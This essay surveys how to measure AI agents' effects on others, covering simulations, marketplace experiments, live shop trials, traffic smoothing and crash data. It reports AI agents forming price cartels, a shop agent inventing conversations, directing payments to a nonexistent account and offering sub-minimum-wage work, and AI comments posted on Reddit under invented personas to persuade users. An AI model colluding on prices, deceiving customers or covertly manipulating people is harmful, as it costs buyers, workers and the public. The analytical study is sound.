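Some model versions do this more often than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high.

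These contests are strong evidence that current models can start price agreements when their goal is profit. They are weaker evidence of how much those agreements cost customers, because the published accounts don't give the price that the same agents would have charged without one. Agreeing on $3 for water raises the price only if competition would have brought it lower, say to $2. Andon Labs could estimate the price without an agreement by repeating the year with email switched off.

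### Users who change their preferences

In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulate customers who learn from experience, an approach they call Marketplace Evaluation. In their demonstration, ten simulated users choose among AI systems that answer factual questions. Each user usually picks a favourite and occasionally tries another. After each answer, the user's preference for that system rises if the answer was correct and falls if it was wrong.

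At every step five users ask one question each, so 100 steps use up the 500 questions in the set. The researchers began with six systems and added a seventh for another 100 steps. The newcomer was Qwen3, the strongest system, in one run and DeepSeek V3.2, an average one, in the other. The table gives each system's benchmark score on the same questions and its share of users' queries.

| System | Benchmark score | Share before Qwen3 joined | Share after Qwen3 joined | Share before DeepSeek joined | Share after DeepSeek joined |
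|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | – | 36.0% | 51.6% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 29.4% | 29.4% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 14.4% | 5.6% | 10.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 21.0% | 11.6% | – | 12.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.2 | 13.8% | 4.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.8 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 14.4 | 12.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The benchmark scores alone would not have predicted these shares. Llama and DeepSeek score almost the same, but in the first 100 steps of the run that included both, DeepSeek got 21.0% of queries and Llama 14.4%. With only ten users, a few lucky answers early on can have a lasting effect, because a user who switches systems rarely tries the old one again.

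Kim and colleagues suggest that a newcomer has difficulty gaining its fair share of a market that one system already dominates. The results in the table give mixed support for this. In the second half of both runs, users could choose among the same seven systems. Qwen3 received 57.8% of queries when it had been there from the start and 36.0% when it arrived late, although the lower figure includes the time users took to discover it. DeepSeek received about 12% whether it arrived late or not.

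Comparing shares before and after a newcomer joins also doesn't measure its effect on the other systems. When DeepSeek joined, Llama's share fell by more than half, but Qwen3's rose. Users were still learning which systems were best, so Llama would probably have lost queries anyway. The right baseline is a run in which the original six systems continue for another 100 steps.

The demonstration also leaves out some kinds of adaptation. Its users learn only from their own questions, not from friends' advice, and they always find out whether an answer was right. Its AI systems don't change when they lose customers.

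### Doubts about simulated societies

Many simulations use language models to represent large groups of people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) objects that researchers usually check whether these agents sound like people, although the conclusions depend on whether the agents make the decisions people would make. A simulated voter can give convincing reasons for a choice that a real voter with the same background would not make. This difference matters most when incentives change, because a model can describe a motive well without acting on it.

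Their other main objection is that a simulation made up of agents exchanging messages may leave out rules, prices and what a platform shows people, or reduce them to a sentence in the prompt. These often affect what people do more than what others tell them does. In *Magentic Marketplace*, for example, changing only the number of search results nearly halved welfare for one model and cut it by two thirds for another. Li and Tao add that the order in which agents act and small changes in wording can alter the outcome, and that researchers often publish a few striking transcripts without showing how much the results vary between runs.

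*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by rebuilding 30 classic experiments on human behaviour, each comparing two or more conditions, such as a group with and without penalties. Eight language models first predicted the direction of each effect from a description. The same models then played the participants, and the researchers checked whether the simulated groups produced the effect. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

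The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when predicting the effect and 0.453 when simulating it. Its simulated groups got the direction right in 66% of runs and wrong in 21%, and showed no effect in the rest. All eight models did better at predicting than at simulating. Memory may explain some of this gap, since the experiments are well known and a model may have read the results. But putting the model's own prediction into the participants' instructions raised the simulation score only to 0.520, a gain that could be due to chance.

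Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to a "bias cascade", in which small errors in individual behaviour grow as participants react to one another. In their example, two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and succeed if their second choices match. The first person always repeats their earlier choice. If the second person can see that earlier choice, a human in that role copies it, while a simulated person picks the opposite.

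Seeing the choice raises the humans' success rate from 50% to 100% but lowers the simulated pair's from 50% to 0%. Yet every individual, human or simulated, chooses 1 exactly half the time in every round. An evaluator who compared only how often each individual makes each choice would find a perfect match and miss that the simulation gets the direction of the effect wrong.

The experiments partly support this explanation. Simulations did worse when more steps lay between the change in conditions and the final outcome, such as when the outcome built up over many rounds. But the researchers assigned the number of steps themselves, and long experiments may be hard to simulate for other reasons. The effect of wording is clearer. GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 when only the phrasing of the participants' general instructions changed.

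### What a simulated society is still good for

Supporters can reply that a simulation can be useful without forecasting the real world. A single run can show that an effect is possible, and repeated runs can compare two rules while keeping other conditions equal. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for such comparisons. It runs a simulated population up to a chosen moment, then splits the run into branches that differ only in one intervention, which nobody can do with a real city or market.

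The argument is strongest when the simulated actors are the systems that companies would use. In Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 is the model being studied rather than a stand-in for a human shopkeeper, so the doubt about whether it decides like a person doesn't apply to its part in the cartel. That doubt still applies to the simulated customers who buy the drinks. Evaluation awareness also remains a concern, since a model that suspects it is in a simulation may collude more or less readily than it would with real money.

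Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, which shows that such agents can form them but not how often they would in real markets. The finding gives developers good reason to look for price agreements before launch, and gives regulators a reason to ask for the emails.

Comparing rules is harder to defend when the actors represent people. The comparison relies on the simulator's errors affecting both rules equally and cancelling out. When Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of comparison, the best model got the direction wrong in about a fifth of runs. *SOCIOVERSE2* checks some of its simulations against real figures, such as a consumer confidence index for months after the model's training data end. A match is evidence that the simulated households track the economy, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a new rule, just as traffic that resembles the log may still react badly to a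 car that departs from it.

Some comparisons depend little on how lifelike the actors are. If a marketplace held all offers until a deadline and then showed them in random order, answering first would bring no advantage, whatever the shopping agents were like. A simulation would be needed only to estimate how much customers' purchases improved. The effect of removing email from a vending contest is less certain, because the agents could still watch each other's prices and learn to keep them high, as the Q-learning programs did without communicating.

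## How can a live experiment measure an effect that spills over to others?

An experiment with real participants can still give an invalid result. The evaluator has to estimate what would have happened to each person without the agent by looking at somebody else, and if the agent has affected that other person too, the comparison is wrong.

Companies usually make this comparison with an A/B test. They give a new version of a product to a random half of their users, leave the rest with the old one, and subtract one group's average from the other's. Randomisation makes the two halves alike beforehand. The subtraction also relies on an assumption called no interference, which Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, describe as each participant's outcome depending only on their own assignment. If z_j is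 1 when buyer j has an agent and 0 when she doesn't, the assumption is

Y_j(z_1, z_2, …, z_n) = Y_j(z_j)

A simple live experiment assumes that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This is reasonable for a spelling checker, since correcting one person's text barely affects anyone else's. The assumption fails when participants compete for the same goods, jobs or stretch of road.

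### A hundred buyers and fifty items

Suppose 100 buyers compete for 50 items in an online market, and every item sells. Without agents, buyers get an average of 0.5 items each. A company then gives fast shopping agents to a random half of the buyers. Those 50 buyers get 35 items, or 0.7 each, which leaves 15 items for the other 50, or 0.3 each. The A/B test shows a gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 items per buyer.

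The company might now expect 0.4 more purchases per buyer if everyone had an agent. But 50 items would still go to 100 buyers, so the rate would return to 0.5 and the gain would be zero. Compared with a market that has no agents, the effects during the test are

with an agent: 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2

without an agent: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

The A/B test subtracts the second figure from the first, so half of the apparent benefit is the loss to people without agents. Researchers couldn't detect this from the test's data alone, because nobody shopped in an agent-free market while it ran.

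Marketers call this error cannibalization bias when it involves sellers. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) explains that treated sellers can outsell the others by taking their customers, without any growth in total sales. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites an early case at eBay, where a simple comparison of buyers made marketing emails look about twice as effective as they were.

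When few users are treated, a trial can measure the effect on them accurately and still miss the effect on everyone else. Evaluators sometimes argue that the treated group is too small to affect others. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) argues this for its trials of seven AI tools in online retail, where it estimates that treated users were a small fraction of the platform's relevant users. Suppose 100 buyers compete for 50 items, so each has a 0.5 chance of getting one. If a single buyer has an agent and always gets her item, the other 99 share 49 items, a rate of 0.495. Comparing her with them gives a gain of 0.505, close to her true gain of 0.5. But the others have lost half an item between them, as much as she gained. That loss is about 0.005 each, which is too small for most trials to detect, and it would grow if more people got agents.

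### Randomising whole markets

Suppose the company runs 20 such markets in separate towns. It gives agents to every buyer in ten randomly chosen towns and to nobody in the other ten. Buyers in both groups get items at a rate of 0.5, so the measured gain is zero, which is the true effect of giving every buyer an agent. This design still can't measure the −0.2 effect, because no town has both buyers with agents and buyers without them.

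Comparing towns with and without agents also assumes that the towns don't affect each other. If agents can shop in neighboring towns and take 5 of the 50 items from each town without agents, buyers in each agent town get 55 items and buyers in each town without agents get 45. The experiment then shows a gain of 0.1, although total purchases haven't changed.

Having few markets makes the result imprecise. The experiment includes 2,000 buyers but only 20 random assignments, one for each town. If the number of items per town has a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two groups of ten towns has a standard error of about 0.045 items per buyer. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 200 towns in each group.

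Holtz and colleagues measured how much the choice of design matters by running two experiments at once on 2.6 million Airbnb listings, for six days in March 2019. Airbnb charged guests a higher platform fee for treated listings than for the rest. The team grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search session into clusters of at most 1,000. They assigned each listing's fee individually in a random quarter of the clusters, and gave every listing in a cluster the same fee in the rest.

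The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when fees were assigned to individual listings, and by 0.277 when they were assigned to whole clusters. Interference therefore accounted for 19.76% of the first estimate, give or take about 9 percentage points. Guests who saw both fees in one search probably switched to the cheaper listings, which they could not do if every listing they saw had the higher fee. The true share is probably larger, because some guests also compare listings from different clusters.

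The published estimates also give a rough figure for the effect on others. Lower-fee listings averaged 0.021 more bookings when they were mixed with higher-fee ones than when their whole cluster had the lower fee. The standard error is 0.014, so the difference could be due to chance, even though the experiment included millions of listings.

Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering can't make the bias worse if spillovers follow a simple linear model and the change pushes demand for all treated sellers in the same direction. The proof does not cover an AI agent that raises some sellers' prices and lowers others', because that would violate the second condition.

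### Switching a market on and off

A company with only one market can run a switchback experiment, in which it repeatedly turns the agents on and off for everyone. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, trace the design to studies of dairy cows around 1940, in which researchers alternated each cow's diet. If 50 new items arrive each day, buyers get 50 items whether the agents are on or off, so the measured gain is again zero. Like the comparison between towns, a switchback experiment never puts buyers with and without agents in the same market at the same time, so it also misses the −0.2.

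A switchback fails when one period affects the next. Suppose the agents also reserve 10 of the following day's items. If the agents were always on, each day would lose 10 items to the day before and take 10 from the day after, so buyers would still get 50. But if the company turns them on every other day, buyers get 60 items on days with agents and 40 on days without. The experiment shows a gain of 0.2 that would disappear if the agents stayed on.

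Longer periods reduce the false gain. If the company switches weekly, it falls to about 0.03, because only the first day after each switch is distorted. Discarding the data from that day removes the rest. Hu and Wager call the discarded time a burn-in period. In the systems they study, halving the error takes about eight times as much data with a standard switchback, but little more than four times as much with well-chosen burn-in periods.

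Carry-over can also hide a real benefit. Hu and Wager describe a ride-hailing company that compares sending the nearest driver with a cleverer rule that keeps drivers where demand will soon be high. Just after the company switches rules, the simple rule starts with drivers the cleverer one left well placed, and the cleverer rule starts with drivers the simple one left badly placed. The experiment therefore underestimates the cleverer rule's benefit.

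But long periods leave few switches. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that such experiments can have many observations but few independent assignments. A ten-week trial that switches weekly has only ten assignments, no matter how many purchases people make. Hu and Wager also assume that past effects fade quickly, which excludes the slower adaptation described earlier. For example, customers who learn a phrase that gets refunds from an agent will still know it when the agent is switched back on.

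Different kinds of interference can also occur together. *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) tested a price rise in a ride-hailing simulator, varying the price by area and over time. Longer periods reduced the simple estimate's bias, but the bias stayed above 70%. The paper attributes the remaining bias to effects that crossed between areas. Holtz and colleagues point out that switchbacks also suit Airbnb poorly because guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, so one person's decision can span several periods.

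### Varying the share of people with agents

To find the −0.2, an evaluator needs to compare buyers without agents across markets where different shares of the other buyers have agents. The company could randomly assign each town a share of buyers to get agents, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, then randomly choose which buyers in that town get them. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) calls this a randomized saturation design. The table extends the example to other shares, assuming that a buyer with an agent is always 7/3 times as likely to get an item as a buyer without one, the same ratio as in the original test.

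| Share of buyers with agents | Rate with an agent | Rate without | A/B result within the town | Effect on buyers without agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.50 | – | – |
| 25% | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 0.50 | – | – | – |

The last column compares buyers without agents in each town with buyers in the towns that have no agents. As agents spread, buyers without them lose more, and the advantage of having one shrinks. An A/B test at any single share of buyers with agents shows a sizeable gain, even though every town buys the same total of 50 items.

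The usual analysis makes two assumptions, set out in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020): markets do not affect each other, and spillover within a market depends only on the share of people treated, not on who they are. The second assumption would fail if, for example, a buyer lost far more when the agents went to people who wanted the same item as she did. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, develop tests that compare untreated people in markets with two different treated shares. An evaluator can use these tests to check whether there is any spillover, or whether each person's spillover stays below a stated limit.

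Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in a large French trial of job counselling, described in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, and the results look much like the example. They randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to offer intensive counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible young graduates. After eight months, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, graduates offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than neighbours who weren't. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have it than graduates in areas without the programme, so most of the apparent benefit came from other people's losses. By twelve months, the gap between graduates offered counselling and their neighbours had also disappeared.

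The loss to neighbours was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether the loss grew with the share of people offered counselling, as it does in the table, and they suggest that 235 markets may have been too few to tell. They also could not measure the effect on less educated people who competed for the same jobs but were not eligible for the trial.

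Varying the share of people who get an agent makes a shortage of markets worse, since a company testing five shares across 20 towns has only four towns for each. If the company only wants to know what happens when everyone has an agent, *Causal clustering* (2023) recommends giving the agent to everyone in some clusters and no one in the others, because intermediate shares add bias to that estimate.

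Spillovers from AI agents can also be positive. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different, private values for the colours, so a good trade could leave both sides better off, unlike with the 50 items. In one game, any player could let an AI "delegate" take a turn. The paper reports that the delegates raised the gains of unassisted counterparts by 21.6%, and argues that they did so by making better offers to everyone.

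An experiment that varied the share of players with AI help would provide stronger evidence of this spillover. The researchers randomised the order in which each group got different kinds of AI help, but players chose when to use it. They may have delegated the turns they found hard and kept the easy ones, which would make the unassisted offers look better even without spillover. Randomly giving the delegate to one or two players in each group would distinguish between the two explanations.

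### Four markets for the same people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial that ran several markets at the same time with the same people and goods. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on their behalf in the office's messaging system, without human approval.

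In two of the four markets, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that participants actually exchanged goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which market was real or that the models varied.

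For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

A price difference directly affects someone else, because the buyer pays whatever the seller gains. The number of deals is harder to interpret. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. As with the 100 buyers, some of those deals may have come at the expense of people with weaker agents. The real market, where everyone had Opus, accounted for 186 of the 782 deals across all four markets. That is slightly less than a quarter, so these figures show no sign that giving everyone a stronger agent creates more trade. Anthropic did not run a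 market in which everyone had Haiku, which would have shown how Haiku users fare when nobody has a better agent.

People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. That sample is too small to show which people prefer, since the true share preferring Opus's results could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Still, the fairness scores suggest that satisfaction surveys may miss this kind of harm.

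All the comparisons between Opus and Haiku within a market come from markets where no goods changed hands. The prices are still a good guide to what these agents would agree on, because the agents negotiated without human help in all four markets. The participants also rated the results before they learned which market was real. But the unreal markets can't show whether someone would have backed out of a bad deal, complained about the bike or asked for a different agent next time.

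Anthropic ran the market four times and could start each agent again from the same instructions, which brought it unusually close to seeing two outcomes for the same actor. But there were only two markets of each kind. Anthropic also cautions that the participants were volunteers from its own staff. They traded with colleagues using money from their employer, and at least one asked for a friendly approach because he didn't want to seem like a haggler. Strangers or companies with more at stake might instruct their agents differently, so the price gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

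### Shadow running

Shadow running lets developers try an agent on live data before it can affect anyone. The agent receives the same information as the existing system and chooses what to do, but the software only records its choices. A person or the existing system still makes the real decisions. Paper trading, described earlier, is shadow running in financial markets.

Shadow running is a good way to find errors. If a shadow agent would have refunded $500 for a $50 order, a reviewer can catch it before any money moves. Shadow running also shows how often the agent disagrees with the people doing the job now, and in which cases.

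A live trial cannot reveal an agent's effects on others if the old system still makes the decisions and the agent's actions are never carried out, because others have no agent actions to react to. Each person j's outcome stays at Y_j(baseline), the outcome under the old system. The agent's next input also depends on what the old system did, as in open-loop replay.

In the market of 100 buyers, the shadow log could also greatly overstate what the agents would achieve. If every buyer had a shadow agent, each agent might find a suitable item and record a purchase, because shadow purchases would leave every item available to the other agents. The log could then show 100 purchases in a market with 50 items.

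## What have trials among real people shown that simulation did not?

A shadow agent records decisions such as refunds without carrying them out, so nobody can react to them. In a live trial, people can bargain, complain, cheat or go elsewhere, sometimes in ways that no programmer thought to simulate. The clearest comparison is a small shop, because the company Andon Labs helped build both a simulated version and a real one.

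### The vending machine and the shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original simulation, in which an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A formula, rather than a language model, calculates what customers buy each day. It uses three values that GPT-4o picks for each product: the usual price, daily sales at that price and how strongly sales respond to price changes. The formula also adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and variety on offer.

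Suppose a drink usually sells ten a day at $2, and sales fall by 1.5% for each 1% rise in price. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, then cuts sales by 30%, to seven a day. This is a reasonable model of an ordinary vending machine, where people either buy or walk away, but customers in the simulation can't ask for a discount.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs ended with an average net worth of $2,218 and a minimum of $476. The one person who tried the task ended with $844.

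In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Staff could message the agent on Slack. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes, and others used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes at a loss. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly every customer was staff. The agent then announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

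Much of the shop's loss was a gain for its customers, so a score based only on profit would misrepresent the agent's effect on them. Customers could also be worse off, because for a time the agent told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said the biggest reason for the gap between simulated and real results was that human customers could interact with the agent. The article says that AI bots played the simulated customers, but the published benchmark used a formula instead, so its customers were even less like real ones.

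His explanation fits the discounts well, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the simulated and real shops also used different models, tools and products, and the real shop ran only once. Andon Labs could test the explanation by adding haggling customers to the simulation and changing nothing else.

The simulation had already revealed some of the agent's other problems. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly thought its stock had arrived, tried to close the business and then contacted the FBI about the daily fee. In the live trial, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee and later told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. A developer who had read the simulated transcripts would have expected such confusion, but not the agent's purchases of tungsten cubes.

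### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a customer database, better web search and a record of what each item cost. The agent also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite the executive.

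We can't tell how much each change helped, because the changes overlapped and the customers changed too. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which may partly explain the improvement there. The company then handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. The formula in Vending-Bench can't represent customers losing interest.

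Other incidents involved people who weren't trying to buy anything. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, the agent proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although it had no information about who they were. It then offered the person who reported the thefts a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A simulation can include shoplifting, but only if someone thinks to add it.

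According to Epoch AI, the second version of Vending-Bench, which draws partly on Andon Labs' real machines, includes unreliable suppliers and late deliveries. These make the simulated business harder to run, but many of the real shop's losses came from customers who talked prices down.

Anthropic's staff were unusual customers, and so were the people at Andon Labs' other sites. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit. At each site, people usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. In one case, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The company admits that these attempts may make the trials less realistic. People in an ordinary office might make far fewer of them, but a public shop could attract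 people who try harder.

### The people who work for the agent

In Vending-Bench, a second software agent stocks the machine and collects the cash, so the physical work never tires or endangers anyone. Andon Labs later gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, and the agents hired people.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested using a high-speed oven instead, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff began displaying its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

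These mistakes wasted the staff's time and could have hurt someone. A simulation could have revealed the pointless egg order, but it would have needed a realistic simulated kitchen worker to show who would notice the danger and whether they would feel able to object. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gives the staff some protection by formally employing them and guaranteeing their pay. This is the right way to treat people in an experiment, but it means the trial can't show how they would fare if their wages depended on the agent's decisions.

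### Cars that smooth traffic for others

In the shop, effects on other people were mostly a by-product. Traffic-smoothing trials measure them directly, because their purpose is to help the surrounding drivers. When one driver in dense traffic brakes slightly, the next brakes harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels backwards along the road. A car that holds the average speed can absorb part of the wave, so the drivers behind it brake less.

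*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. People drove in a single lane until a stop-and-go wave formed. One car then started smoothing the traffic, controlled by a program or, in the second experiment, by a trained driver. The table compares averages across all the cars during the first wave and during the best period of control.

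| Who set the smoothing car's speed | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Excessive braking (events per car per km) | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, with a target from an observer | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, with a target from an observer | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | +9.8% |
| Program that worked out its own target | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | −2.5% |

The smoothing car was one of about 21. Even if it had used no fuel, the average would have fallen by only about 5%, so most of the saving must have come from the other cars. In the first two experiments, the wave came back when the car stopped smoothing. With the trained driver, fuel use rose again from 17.0 to 21.6 litres. These reversals are strong evidence that the car caused the change.

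The size of the benefit is less certain. In the first experiment, the fuel saving was 42.5% in the best period but about 33% over the whole time the program was in control. The saving also depends on the baseline. In the third experiment, the cars used 17.7 litres before the strong wave formed and 20.9 under control, so the program removed much, but not all, of the extra fuel use caused by the wave.

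The drivers were university employees who knew about the smoothing car. The researchers told them to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they wouldn't smooth the traffic themselves. This made the car's effect easier to see, but it also dictated part of the behaviour that would matter on a real road. The drivers also couldn't change lanes, whereas on a highway someone may move into the gap the smoothing car leaves.

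### A hundred cars near Nashville

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for highway driving in a one-lane simulation that replayed recorded journeys from Interstate 24 in Tennessee. With 4% of vehicles under control, the simulation predicted fuel savings of over 15% on journeys with many stop-and-go waves. Replay is easier to defend here than in a merge, because a car mainly affects the traffic behind it and the recorded driver ahead has little reason to react. The controllers still worked when the team added lane changes to the simulation.

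*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that, in a test before the large trial, one controlled Toyota dissolved a nearby wave in heavy traffic on the same highway. The large trial, described in Lee, Wang and colleagues' *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), used 100 cars on the open road. According to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), the cars were Nissan Rogues, and the test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 on a stretch of road full of sensors.

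The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of highway traffic by at least 10%. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the team's results, reports energy savings of 15% to 20% in traffic near the controlled cars, not across the whole highway. The predicted saving is similar, but it applies to journeys with many waves, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

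The field result also relies partly on modelling. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the project depended heavily on models that calculate a vehicle's energy use from how it moves. The researchers checked these models by running a real Toyota on rollers in a laboratory. Errors in the fuel model may partly cancel when comparing two groups of cars, but the result is still an estimate because fuel use was not measured directly in every car.

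Establishing a baseline is also much harder on a highway than on the ring. Traffic volume, weather and accidents change throughout the day, and some waves fade on their own. Drivers near the controlled cars may also have used different lanes or driven at different times than those farther away.

Suppose average fuel use varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 8%. If researchers compare five test days with five ordinary days, the standard error of the difference is

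8 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 5.1 percentage points

A true saving of 10% would be about two standard errors, which is not convincing with so few days. Switching the controllers on and off at random over many weeks, as in the switchback experiments described earlier, would give a better estimate. The trial suggests that the benefit can persist with real drivers on a multi-lane road, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much fuel a city would save.

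### What crash records count

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared the crash record of the company's taxis over their first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with that of human drivers. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

These are large benefits to people outside the car. A simulator could not have shown them with the same confidence, because it would have needed accurate models of the rare mistakes that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers make around the car.

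The human baseline is a crash rate per mile, based on police reports from the areas where the taxis operate. Location matters because a mile on a busy city street carries more risk to pedestrians than a mile on a highway. Human drivers also leave some minor crashes unreported, while companies with driverless cars have to report theirs, so human drivers would look safer than they are if researchers ignored this difference. The baseline describes average drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the taxi matches the careful, competent driver in the new global rules.

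Kusano and colleagues count crashes regardless of who was at fault, which helps measure effects on others. If a driverless car brakes for a plastic bag and another car hits it from behind, the other driver may be legally responsible, but the driverless car still contributed to the crash.

The total number of injury crashes can fall while some people become worse off. Suppose human drivers have 20 injury crashes over some distance, and in five of them another vehicle hits them from behind. Driverless cars have eight over the same distance, six of them from behind. The total is 60% lower, but people driving behind the cars are slightly worse off. An evaluator should therefore compare these rear-end crashes separately, and check how often people run into human-driven cars at the same kinds of places.

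Crash data omit other burdens besides the hard braking that prevents a crash. A cyclist may have to leave the bike lane because a taxi has stopped in it, or a stalled car can delay a bus full of people. The company's sensors may record some of these events, but outsiders usually can't compare them with a human baseline.

### People who did not agree to take part

A trial of driverless taxis can affect nearby cyclists who didn't choose to take part, as well as passengers who chose to ride. Online experiments can also affect bystanders, and their designers sometimes deliberately keep people unaware of the experiment.

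In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used AI to guess users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts and tailor arguments to them. The forum's moderators, whose rules banned undisclosed AI comments, revealed the experiment in April 2025.

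The researchers reported in a draft that AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. After the public criticism, they decided not to publish the study, so the size of the effect is hard to assess. A simulated user could have shown that the comments sounded convincing, but not whether real people would change their minds.

Secrecy made the reactions more natural, because people on the forum didn't know they were responding to an AI. But it also meant they couldn't refuse to take part. The number of changed minds doesn't measure the harm to someone who had sympathised with an invented survivor, or the effect on later users, who have more reason to doubt that they are talking to a person. A study could instead recruit volunteers and tell them that some participants may be AI. This would be somewhat less realistic but would still measure real people's opinions.

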